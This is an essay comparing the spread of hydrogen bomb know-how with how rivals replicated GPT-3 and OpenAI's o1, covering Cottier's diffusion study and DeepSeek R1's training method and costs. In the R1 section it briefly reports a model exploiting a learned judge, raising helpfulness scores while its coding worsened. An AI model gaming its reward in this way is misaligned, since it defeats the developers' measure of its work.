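Dobson and Selden thought their atomic bomb design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. It needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so only a country that already has an atomic bomb can build a hydrogen bomb.

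The atomic scientists had always denied that a single secret separated countries with the atomic bomb from those without it. The hydrogen bomb came much closer to having such a secret. Wellerstein recounts in *From classified to commonplace* that the builders of the atomic bomb expected the new weapon to be a simple upgrade. The physicist Edward Teller worked on it for nearly a decade, and all his early ideas failed. Early in 1951, Teller developed a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam into the first workable design, which the United States confirmed with a test in 1952. By then much of the public already believed in a hydrogen bomb secret, because scientists under a government gag order kept mentioning what they were not allowed to discuss.

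This history fits poorly with Wiener's argument. The Americans had money, experienced physicists and, at first, confidence that a hydrogen bomb could be built, but they were stuck for years without the right idea. Part of the delay does fit his argument, because serious doubts arose about whether the early designs could ever work. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, notes that these doubts slowed the Americans and that no later program faced them.

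The other four powers all followed, over a span of sixteen years. Two of the dates are open to argument.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between the two | Years after the American hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1966 or 1967 | 2 or 3 | 14 or 15 |
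| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |

The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. An American panel under Hans Bethe examined the fallout and concluded that fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of the energy, so it did not count the device as a true hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, call the American habit of downgrading it a curious reflex, partly national in origin. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb in the megaton range on 22 November 1955. The 1953 device was tested less than a year after the American test, so its designers must have been well on their way before anyone had shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

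*The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts a test on 28 December 1966 as China's first hydrogen bomb test, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. Other writers use the test of 17 June 1967. On either date, China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any of the other four countries.

China and France developed hydrogen bombs long after the United States did in 1952, largely because they had no atomic bomb until the 1960s. Most of the later countries took less time than the United States to get from their first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, and only France took longer. MacKenzie cautiously concludes that bomb-makers' unwritten skills matter less for developing a hydrogen bomb than for developing an atomic bomb.

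France was unusually slow to build a hydrogen bomb. When it tested its first atomic bomb, it had already known for eight years that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and it still needed eight more years to build one. China, a much poorer country, took two or three years after its first atomic test, so lack of industry cannot easily explain the French delay. France may have lacked the design idea, or its leaders may not have pushed hard enough. Wellerstein reports that after China's test in 1967, President de Gaulle asked whether France would be the only one of the five nuclear powers not to reach the thermonuclear level. France tested its bomb the next year. The timing suggests that political priority mattered, though a government can also start pushing because its scientists are stuck.

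How far each country found the idea alone is still partly unsettled. The idea dates from 1951, and the spy Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could not have learned it there. Nor could the British scientists who had worked there, because the United States ended the collaboration in 1946. In 2008 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in a book that another spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret. According to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008), historians considered the case sketchy but worth investigating. Zhang writes that Western literature still contains very little about how China built its bomb. MacKenzie describes modern hydrogen bombs as based on the American design or on equivalents that others developed independently. Independent development seems the most likely account for at least some of the four countries.

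The hydrogen bomb's design stayed secret from the public much longer than from rival governments. Howard Morland, a journalist without extensive scientific training, spent two years piecing it together from open publications, conversations with former laboratory staff and exchanges with physicists. In 1979 the American government sued to stop The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, from printing his article. It dropped the case after a college newspaper published a different account of the secret, and reporters were bored when Morland presented his discovery to them.

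His article made a method public, so it tests whether a lack of knowledge had been holding countries back. Wellerstein finds that, with the possible exception of Israel, no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War. He concludes that information was not the obstacle, because a country still needed materials, know-how, experience with atomic bombs and a large nuclear industry. The test is weaker than it looks, since few countries outside the five could have used the information and some of those may not have wanted the weapon. But it does show that 28 years of secrecy about the central idea had not been the only thing stopping other countries from building a hydrogen bomb.

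### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examine the "know-how" in Wellerstein's list and challenge the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. Textbook physics will survive in libraries, but they argue that making weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die. Their successors would have to reinvent nuclear weapons, which would be much harder than copying them.

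Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins with wartime Los Alamos. In early 1943 the physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb, but they underestimated how much work remained. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi, recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

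The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace judgment, which they had learned from older colleagues and from seeing how their own designs performed in tests. Only a few dozen people in the United States had the full experience. The designers had a motive to stress judgment, as MacKenzie admits, because the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that such judgment was important.

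The third body of evidence is the record of countries that tried to copy a bomb. Soviet designers already had Fuchs's description. So officials asked Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, why he needed as many as the 70 people he had requested. He eventually needed many times that number.

Britain is the more telling example because it had people as well as papers. More than twenty scientists had come back from Los Alamos, and they helped write a working manual from memory. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover all of atomic energy. By early 1952 the program had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British had meant to copy the American bomb, but they took five years, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, and their bomb differed from it substantially.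 Lack of skill accounts for only part of the delay, because other government departments were slow to release skilled workers and Britain had less to spend on plutonium.

Pakistan reportedly received the complete design of a tested bomb from China and still needed several years to master it. MacKenzie quotes an American official as saying that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, searched the open literature thoroughly and had plenty of computing power, but after some fifteen years of work it still had no bomb by 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, but so did an Israeli air raid that disabled its reactor in 1981.

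MacKenzie acknowledges, however, that the first tests of the foreign programs up to the mid-1990s all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the essential skill can pass only from person to person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one of them left the tower under the device standing. Livermore had tried a new design, while the Soviet and British teams had begun by copying a proven weapon. Having a proven weapon to copy evidently helps a good deal, even when the copying is hard.

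MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. Later builders had an easier task than the first because they knew that a bomb could be built and roughly how hard it was. The British test of 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build one, and China's test in 1964 did the same for developing countries. Later programs could also concentrate on one material, whereas the Manhattan Project had paid for two, and they could buy computers and machines that the pioneers had to build. Some also had engineers with experience from civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the dates can't show how long design alone takes, since nearly every country was building factories for the material at the same time.

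The Nth Country Experiment removes that last complication, and in it two or three physicists designed a bomb in about three years. This contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it may seem to, because the physicists at Livermore only had to describe a bomb, while the British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble making one. Frank, who ran the briefings, shared the sociologists' view. He dismissed the postwar belief in a secret that one country could pass to another "on a few pieces of paper", and thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints.

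The weapons laboratories took the risk of losing skills seriously. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that archivists at Los Alamos were gathering blueprints and test data, and interviewing retired designers on record to capture details that blueprints leave out. Ten years later Linton Brooks, the head of the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus" (Slate, *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*). These are warnings about skills that might disappear. No country has yet stopped nuclear weapons work for two generations and then tried to resume it, so the strongest part of the argument remains untested.

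### Plutonium and software

Some of this applies to AI. Livermore needed a few employees to design a bomb, but making the plutonium would have taken a reactor and hundreds of workers. Similarly, a company that has read about a new training method may still lack the chips to use it. The method may also be harder to use than it looks on paper, since training a large model takes skills that publications leave out.

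The comparison between bombs and AI models fails when somebody steals the finished product. Each kilogram of plutonium has to come out of a reactor, so a country that owns one bomb still has to make the material for a second. Frank was right that a few pieces of paper could not transfer a bomb. Pakistan had a complete design and still had to produce its own fissile material. A model's weights can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone who steals the file has a working model.

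Software can also contain some of the know-how. An engineer who copies a training program gets thousands of small decisions in a form that a computer can run, including some that the original programmers never explained. The weapons designers' experience suggests a limit to this, because even with a million lines of code they needed judgment to know when to distrust the result. But they could check that judgment only in nuclear tests, which were expensive and eventually stopped. AI developers run experiments all the time, so a newcomer with enough chips can acquire the missing judgment much faster than a bomb designer could.

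## GPT-3 and its successors, 2020 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and, unusually for the time, held back the full version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a paper and a small version, then released larger versions one at a time, an approach known as staged release. In August two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, announced that they had replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their version predicted text about as well as OpenAI's in most of the tests they ran, though such tests are a weak measure of how well a model writes. OpenAI released the full model in November.

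Gokaslan later told an interviewer that with enough money and the training software Nvidia published that September, a high-school student could have done it. Money soon became important because GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights to GPT-2's 1.5 billion and took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train. OpenAI explained the method in a long paper but did not release the weights. This time, outsiders could not obtain a copy for almost two years, until one of the world's richest technology companies produced one.

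### Cottier's study of nine models

The fullest account of those two years is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022. Cottier looked at nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, meaning that all its weights take part in every calculation, and was trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Seven of the nine qualified. To count as a replication, a model had to have the same design as the original, be trained from scratch, and score within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests.

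Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, working from public sources and from interviews or emails with around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He says that many of his figures are best guesses that could be several times too high or too low, and he warned at the top of his database that most of its cells would stay empty. He left out theft and leaks by staff because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

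His first main result is that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. His second is that Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them.

Both figures understate the lag. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019, seven months before OpenAI announced it, which would put Gopher fourteen months behind. The public did not hear of Gopher until December 2021. OPT scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which only just met the threshold, and people who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT was very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3, and he told a reader that he would probably no longer class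 it as a successful replication. In November 2022, thirty months after GPT-3's publication, he was 90 per cent confident that there was no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

The copy was much cheaper than the original. Rethink Priorities gives these estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
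| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips account for much of the saving. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which had 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100 that OpenAI had used and cost about the same to rent. If the published figures are right, Meta also ran its chips at 47 per cent of their peak speed, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-3. Together these two differences account for a factor of about 5.6 in a total saving of about sevenfold. The better use of the chips came partly from the A100's larger memory and partly from software that others had published in the meantime. A follower that waited two years therefore paid much less without learning anything OpenAI had kept secret.

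### Who followed, and what had held them back

By September 2022 Cottier had found about a dozen models in GPT-3's class. The table gives the main ones, with his estimates of when each finished training. He compared Chinese and Korean models with GPT-3 only loosely, since they worked mostly in languages other than English.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
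| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | About May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | About June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | About July 2021 | Probably as good |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | About September 2021 | Probably as good |
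| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar on tests, worse in use |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | Similar on tests, worse in use |

Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Once GPT-3's results showed this, they built similar models. For everyone else, the main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people who knew how to train a model of that size. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that only AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had built a GPT-3-like model by mid-2022.

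Both sides of the argument about secrecy can cite this result. Google and DeepMind had everything they needed but were slow to act until a rival showed them that it was worthwhile, which supports the possibility claim. The other organizations knew that GPT-3 worked and could read how OpenAI had made it, but most of them still couldn't afford to make one, which counts against the bottleneck claim. A demonstration is most useful to organizations that already have the means to build the model themselves, and in 2020 there were very few of them.

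The first half of the finding is less certain than the second. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before it heard of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 and helped lead the work on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This suggests that the laboratory was already fairly convinced and needed its managers to commit more money. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that researchers at the forefront found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. OpenAI had also published a paper in January 2020 showing that a model's errors fall predictably as it gets more compute, data and weights, so a careful reader could have anticipated GPT-3 four months before it appeared. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind took seven. Cottier attributes the difference to how closely each was paying attention.

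Attention also explains why he ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up the followers, ahead of free compute from sponsors and open-source training software. The GPT-3 paper showed in May that such a model was possible, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis* that it came out without a blog post and drew remarkably little interest from researchers. OpenAI had deliberately written it to avoid hype. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Then, in July, outsiders whom OpenAI had allowed to use the model over the internet posted Twitter examples of it writing working computer code. Far more people took notice once they could see the model at work, and searches peaked within two weeks.

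### How much the published methods were worth

All nine projects published how they had trained their models, including the design of the network and the hyperparameters, settings such as how strongly each training step adjusts the weights. Developers find good settings by trial and error on smaller models, which uses up compute. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing them saves a follower about 8 per cent of the total compute cost, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 20 per cent. OpenAI did not release its training code. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open code delayed Meta by two weeks and delayed EleutherAI, a weaker follower made up of volunteers who also set out to copy GPT-3, by about two months.

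A single discovery about training was worth far more than any of this. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study with a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its formula predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

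loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, has a calculated loss of about 2.00 and needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Cottier then looked for the combination of weights and tokens that gives the same loss with the least compute. It has about 15 billion weights and nearly 1.2 trillion tokens, and needs about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. The same loss doesn't guarantee the same skill at every task, but DeepMind's own results support the calculation, since Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher and did much better.

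A factor of three is about a year of algorithmic progress at the rate Aschenbrenner gives. DeepMind published the finding behind it. The finding might not have stayed exclusive for long anyway, because EleutherAI, a small group of volunteers, had already come across the same effect by accident. In late 2021 EleutherAI had planned to stop training its own model after about 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 had used, but the model was still improving, so the group continued to 400 billion. It had not worked out the general rule, and it understood what it had seen only when DeepMind's paper came out.

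### The skill needed to train a large model

Cottier thinks that a core team needed at least two years of collective experience training models with billions of weights. About 40 per cent of the people on successful teams worked on infrastructure, such as splitting one model across hundreds of chips and keeping them all busy, rather than on inventing methods. One researcher told him that the work took less creativity than most people believed, but that a team had to understand what was going on and be able to debug it.

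Skill and compute can partly replace each other. In a simplified version of his model, the compute bill is

cost = *K* × *Q* × *c* / *U*,

where *Q* is the number of operations in the final training run, *c* is the price of one operation on a chip running at full speed, *U* is the share of that speed the team actually achieves, and *K* allows for experiments and failed runs. A very good team might manage *K* = 2 and *U* = 0.5. A less experienced one might have *K* = 5 and *U* = 0.3, and would pay about four times as much for the same model. The best laboratories also pay less for each operation because they own their chips. Putting these together, Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 for about $2 million in 2022. With about $10 million, four people with two years of experience between them could have done it.

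In this model, skill is worth a few million dollars, which is a lot for a university department but very little for Meta. Salaries for an average project came to about $1.7 million, a sixteenth of the compute cost, but they don't reflect how hard it was to find the right people. This kind of tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier than it was for British and Soviet bomb-makers. Much of it was already built into open software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and EleutherAI all used.

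### If OpenAI had kept quiet

Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to build a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. His 90 per cent interval is 1 to 18 months.

Cottier first asked when the field would have expected a model as large as GPT-3. Average trends in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. A trend that allowed for unusually large projects pointed to July 2020, two months after it appeared. One researcher suggested that GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories by about a year. Cottier weighted these three figures 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of about 11 months. He then cut this to six, mainly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018 and insiders such as Turc had not been very surprised. The estimate is an informed guess,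 and another person could reasonably double or halve it.

OpenAI and DeepMind both held papers back. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the developers following them significantly, but he gives no figure. The Gopher delay must have had only a modest effect on the other leading developers, because by the time the paper appeared, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with nearly twice as many weights and Google had finished PaLM.

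An OpenAI employee told an interviewer that the company had delayed GPT-3 partly out of concern about the race towards more powerful AI, but that a delay of a few months hardly counted. The employee said the wait was tense because another group might have published first. A developer that keeps quiet about a model doesn't know how close its rivals are, so it can't tell whether it gains anything from the secrecy.

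### Did EleutherAI fail, or did it stop?

Much of the evidence that compute held back small groups comes from EleutherAI, which programmers and hobbyists founded in July 2020 to make a free copy of GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had earlier tried to replicate GPT-2 on chips that Google lent to researchers. According to VentureBeat, the group calculated that training a model like GPT-3 on Google's chips would take at least two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, then offered its hardware. According to EleutherAI's first annual retrospective, CoreWeave would supply the chips for a model of GPT-3's scale, the volunteers would publish the weights and prominently thank the company, and neither side would pay the other.

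In 2021 Leahy told The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* that the model, meant to match GPT-3's 175 billion weights, could be ready as early as August. But a worldwide chip shortage halted the work. When the new cluster was ready, the team needed two weeks to get its unfamiliar network working properly. Later the training run crashed more than once because somebody had forgotten to clear the storage. The model released in February 2022 had 20 billion weights. The group's paper, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), described it as the largest dense model of its kind with public weights that its authors knew of. It took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute to train and was clearly weaker.

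Cottier counts this as a failed replication and blames a lack of chips. But EleutherAI may have stopped by choice, since it made no serious attempt at a model the size of GPT-3 after February 2022. EleutherAI says it had trained large models only because researchers could not otherwise get access to one. By the end of 2022, several models larger than its own were public, the biggest as large as GPT-3, so the group could study models instead of building them. Cottier himself thought that by December 2022 EleutherAI could probably have matched GPT-3 using Chinchilla's method, if it had collected enough text.

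This objection mostly doesn't fit the dates. EleutherAI released its small model three months before Meta published OPT, when it still wanted a free copy of GPT-3 and nobody else had supplied one. Until then, the shortage of chips best explains why EleutherAI hadn't built one. The objection does apply to the months after OPT, so EleutherAI's record can't show how long a determined group of volunteers would have needed to build one.

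EleutherAI had trouble with expertise and with keeping its people, as well as with chips. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill to build a full-sized one. His colleague Stella Biderman said they had spent a lot of time asking researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for advice, and had probably been a bit lucky. After the release, many of the leading members left, some for OpenAI and others for new companies. EleutherAI said it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

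### Cottier's forecasts about secrecy

In late 2022, Cottier was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years. This came true within months. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, which every project in his study had published. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Cottier was also 65 per cent confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models, and that has held too. Google keeps the weights of its flagship Gemini models private and openly releases only smaller models.

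Cottier also expected that for at least five years some developers would keep responding to secrecy with openness, as Meta and EleutherAI had done. He gave a 70 per cent chance that at least one such developer would stay within a year of the best models. With about a year left to run, the forecast looks right so far, although he had Meta in mind, and many of the leading open models have since come from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. He thought it more likely than not that such openness would end after five years, either because the leaders had got too far ahead or because even supporters of openness had come to see release as too dangerous.

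He had only moderate hopes of persuading researchers to be more discreet. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that private talks would lead the top developers to withhold even one more insight a year as important as Chinchilla's. He also expected developers to withhold more to protect commercial secrets, as OpenAI soon did with GPT-4.

Because his first forecast came true, we can learn less from his study about later models. He found that a lack of algorithmic insights was not a serious obstacle for GPT-3's followers because most of those insights were public. He added that if compute became cheaper while models stayed closed, keeping methods secret would matter more than it did in 2022.

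## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI had published how it built GPT-3, but when it announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, it published the results and withheld the method. Competitors knew that the method worked but had to find out for themselves how to do it, which is the closest AI has come to the situation Wiener described after Hiroshima. Several succeeded within months, and one of them, DeepSeek, published its own method in January 2025, so outsiders can judge how much competitors had needed to discover.

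### The announcement of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) consists mostly of test scores. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 83 per cent when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, o1 beat experts with doctorates. Customers at first got only an early version, o1-preview, which solved 45 per cent of the AIME problems.

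Two charts showed that o1's AIME score rose steadily both with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used to think about each problem. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more of it. OpenAI said this training had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. It also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples.

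Besides learning that such a model was possible, competitors now knew which family of methods worked, that more training kept helping, and what a successful chain of thought looked like. But OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the rewards, the practice problems or the size of the model. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary. Its reasons included wanting to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, for example for signs of manipulation, and, as it openly stated, "competitive advantage".

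### The models that followed

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of reasoning models in November 2024, and Google released one in December. In January 2025, Moonshot AI, also Chinese, released Kimi k1.5, and DeepSeek released R1. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview with the investor Kevin Xu, notes that R1 came out on 20 January, the day of President Trump's inauguration, and that the West took about a week to grasp the release's significance.

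R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems. DeepSeek took a little over four months to pass the score that OpenAI had announced in September. A later version of o1, dated 17 December, scored 79.2 per cent, and DeepSeek matched it in about five weeks. By then OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3.

Release dates can also make a follower look slower than it was. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after o1's announcement, but Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

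### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both started from V3-Base, the pretrained network behind DeepSeek's V3. R1-Zero was an experiment to see whether reinforcement learning alone could produce reasoning, and R1 was the model DeepSeek meant people to use.

Post-training usually begins with example answers, but DeepSeek left them out for R1-Zero because it suspected human examples would keep the network from finding better ways to reason. It told the network to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check.

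In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the code on test cases. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in the journal Nature, lists the practice material in its supplement: 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

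DeepSeek could have trained a second network to judge the reasoning, but a model under training tends to learn to exploit flaws in such a judge. DeepSeek saw this happen elsewhere in the project, when it used a network to judge helpfulness. The model's scores from that judge kept rising while it got worse at programming.

The algorithm that turns rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the network writes a group of 16 answers, and each answer gets a reward *r*. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage *A*, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than its group:

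*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. The format reward makes no difference, since it raises every answer's reward and the mean by the same amount. The rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a right answer affects training more when right answers are rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the network learns nothing about correctness from that question.

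The training software then changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. For each answer it tries to increase

min(*ρ* × *A*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *β* × *D*,

averaged over the group. Here *ρ* is the probability that the updated network gives to the answer, divided by the probability before the update. The clip function holds *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, which removes the incentive to change the network too much at once. *D* measures how far the network has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and DeepSeek set its weight *β* to 0.001. Every 400 steps it replaced the earlier copy with the current network.

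The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This is difficult when the model may revise its reasoning partway through. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting the second network, but it was not essential. In DeepSeek's tests on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

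R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over many attempts. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had rewarded the network for using them. DeepSeek's engineers contributed to these gains by doubling the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, after which both length and score jumped.

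### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. First, it collected R1-Zero's correct solutions to a few thousand problems, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on them. Second, it trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language. Third, it had this model write many more solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning, which near the end also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

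The table compares DeepSeek's results with those of the December version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), % | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science), % | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
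| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), % | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), % | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 roughly matched o1 on problems whose answers a program can check. It was far behind on obscure facts, which a model has to learn in pretraining and can't work out by reasoning longer. So DeepSeek had reproduced o1's new reasoning ability but not its breadth of knowledge. Some of R1's scores may also be slightly inflated, because DeepSeek removed test questions from its training data by searching for matching strings of words, a method it concedes misses paraphrases.

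### What R1 cost

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Newspapers widely and mistakenly reported this figure, rounded to about $6 million, as the cost of building R1. DeepSeek did not disclose the additional cost of R1 until the Nature version of the R1 paper appeared in September 2025. Its supplement gives 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the examples and 41,000 for R1, a total of 147,000 hours or $294,000. The R1-Zero and R1 training runs together took less than twelve days on 512 chips.

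These figures estimate what it would cost to rent chips for the successful runs. They exclude earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries, data collection and DeepSeek's trials of the R1 method on a smaller model. If experiments and failures multiplied the compute bill as much as Cottier estimates they did for GPT-3 and OPT, V3 would have cost about $20 million in compute. DeepSeek also did not rent its chips by the hour. According to Xu, it runs its own data center, a practice it adopted from the hedge fund that finances it. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost about $51 million to buy, excluding the building and the network.

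Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, V3. The rule of thumb used for GPT-3, six operations per weight per token, gives a similar result. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little. If that is right, training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1.

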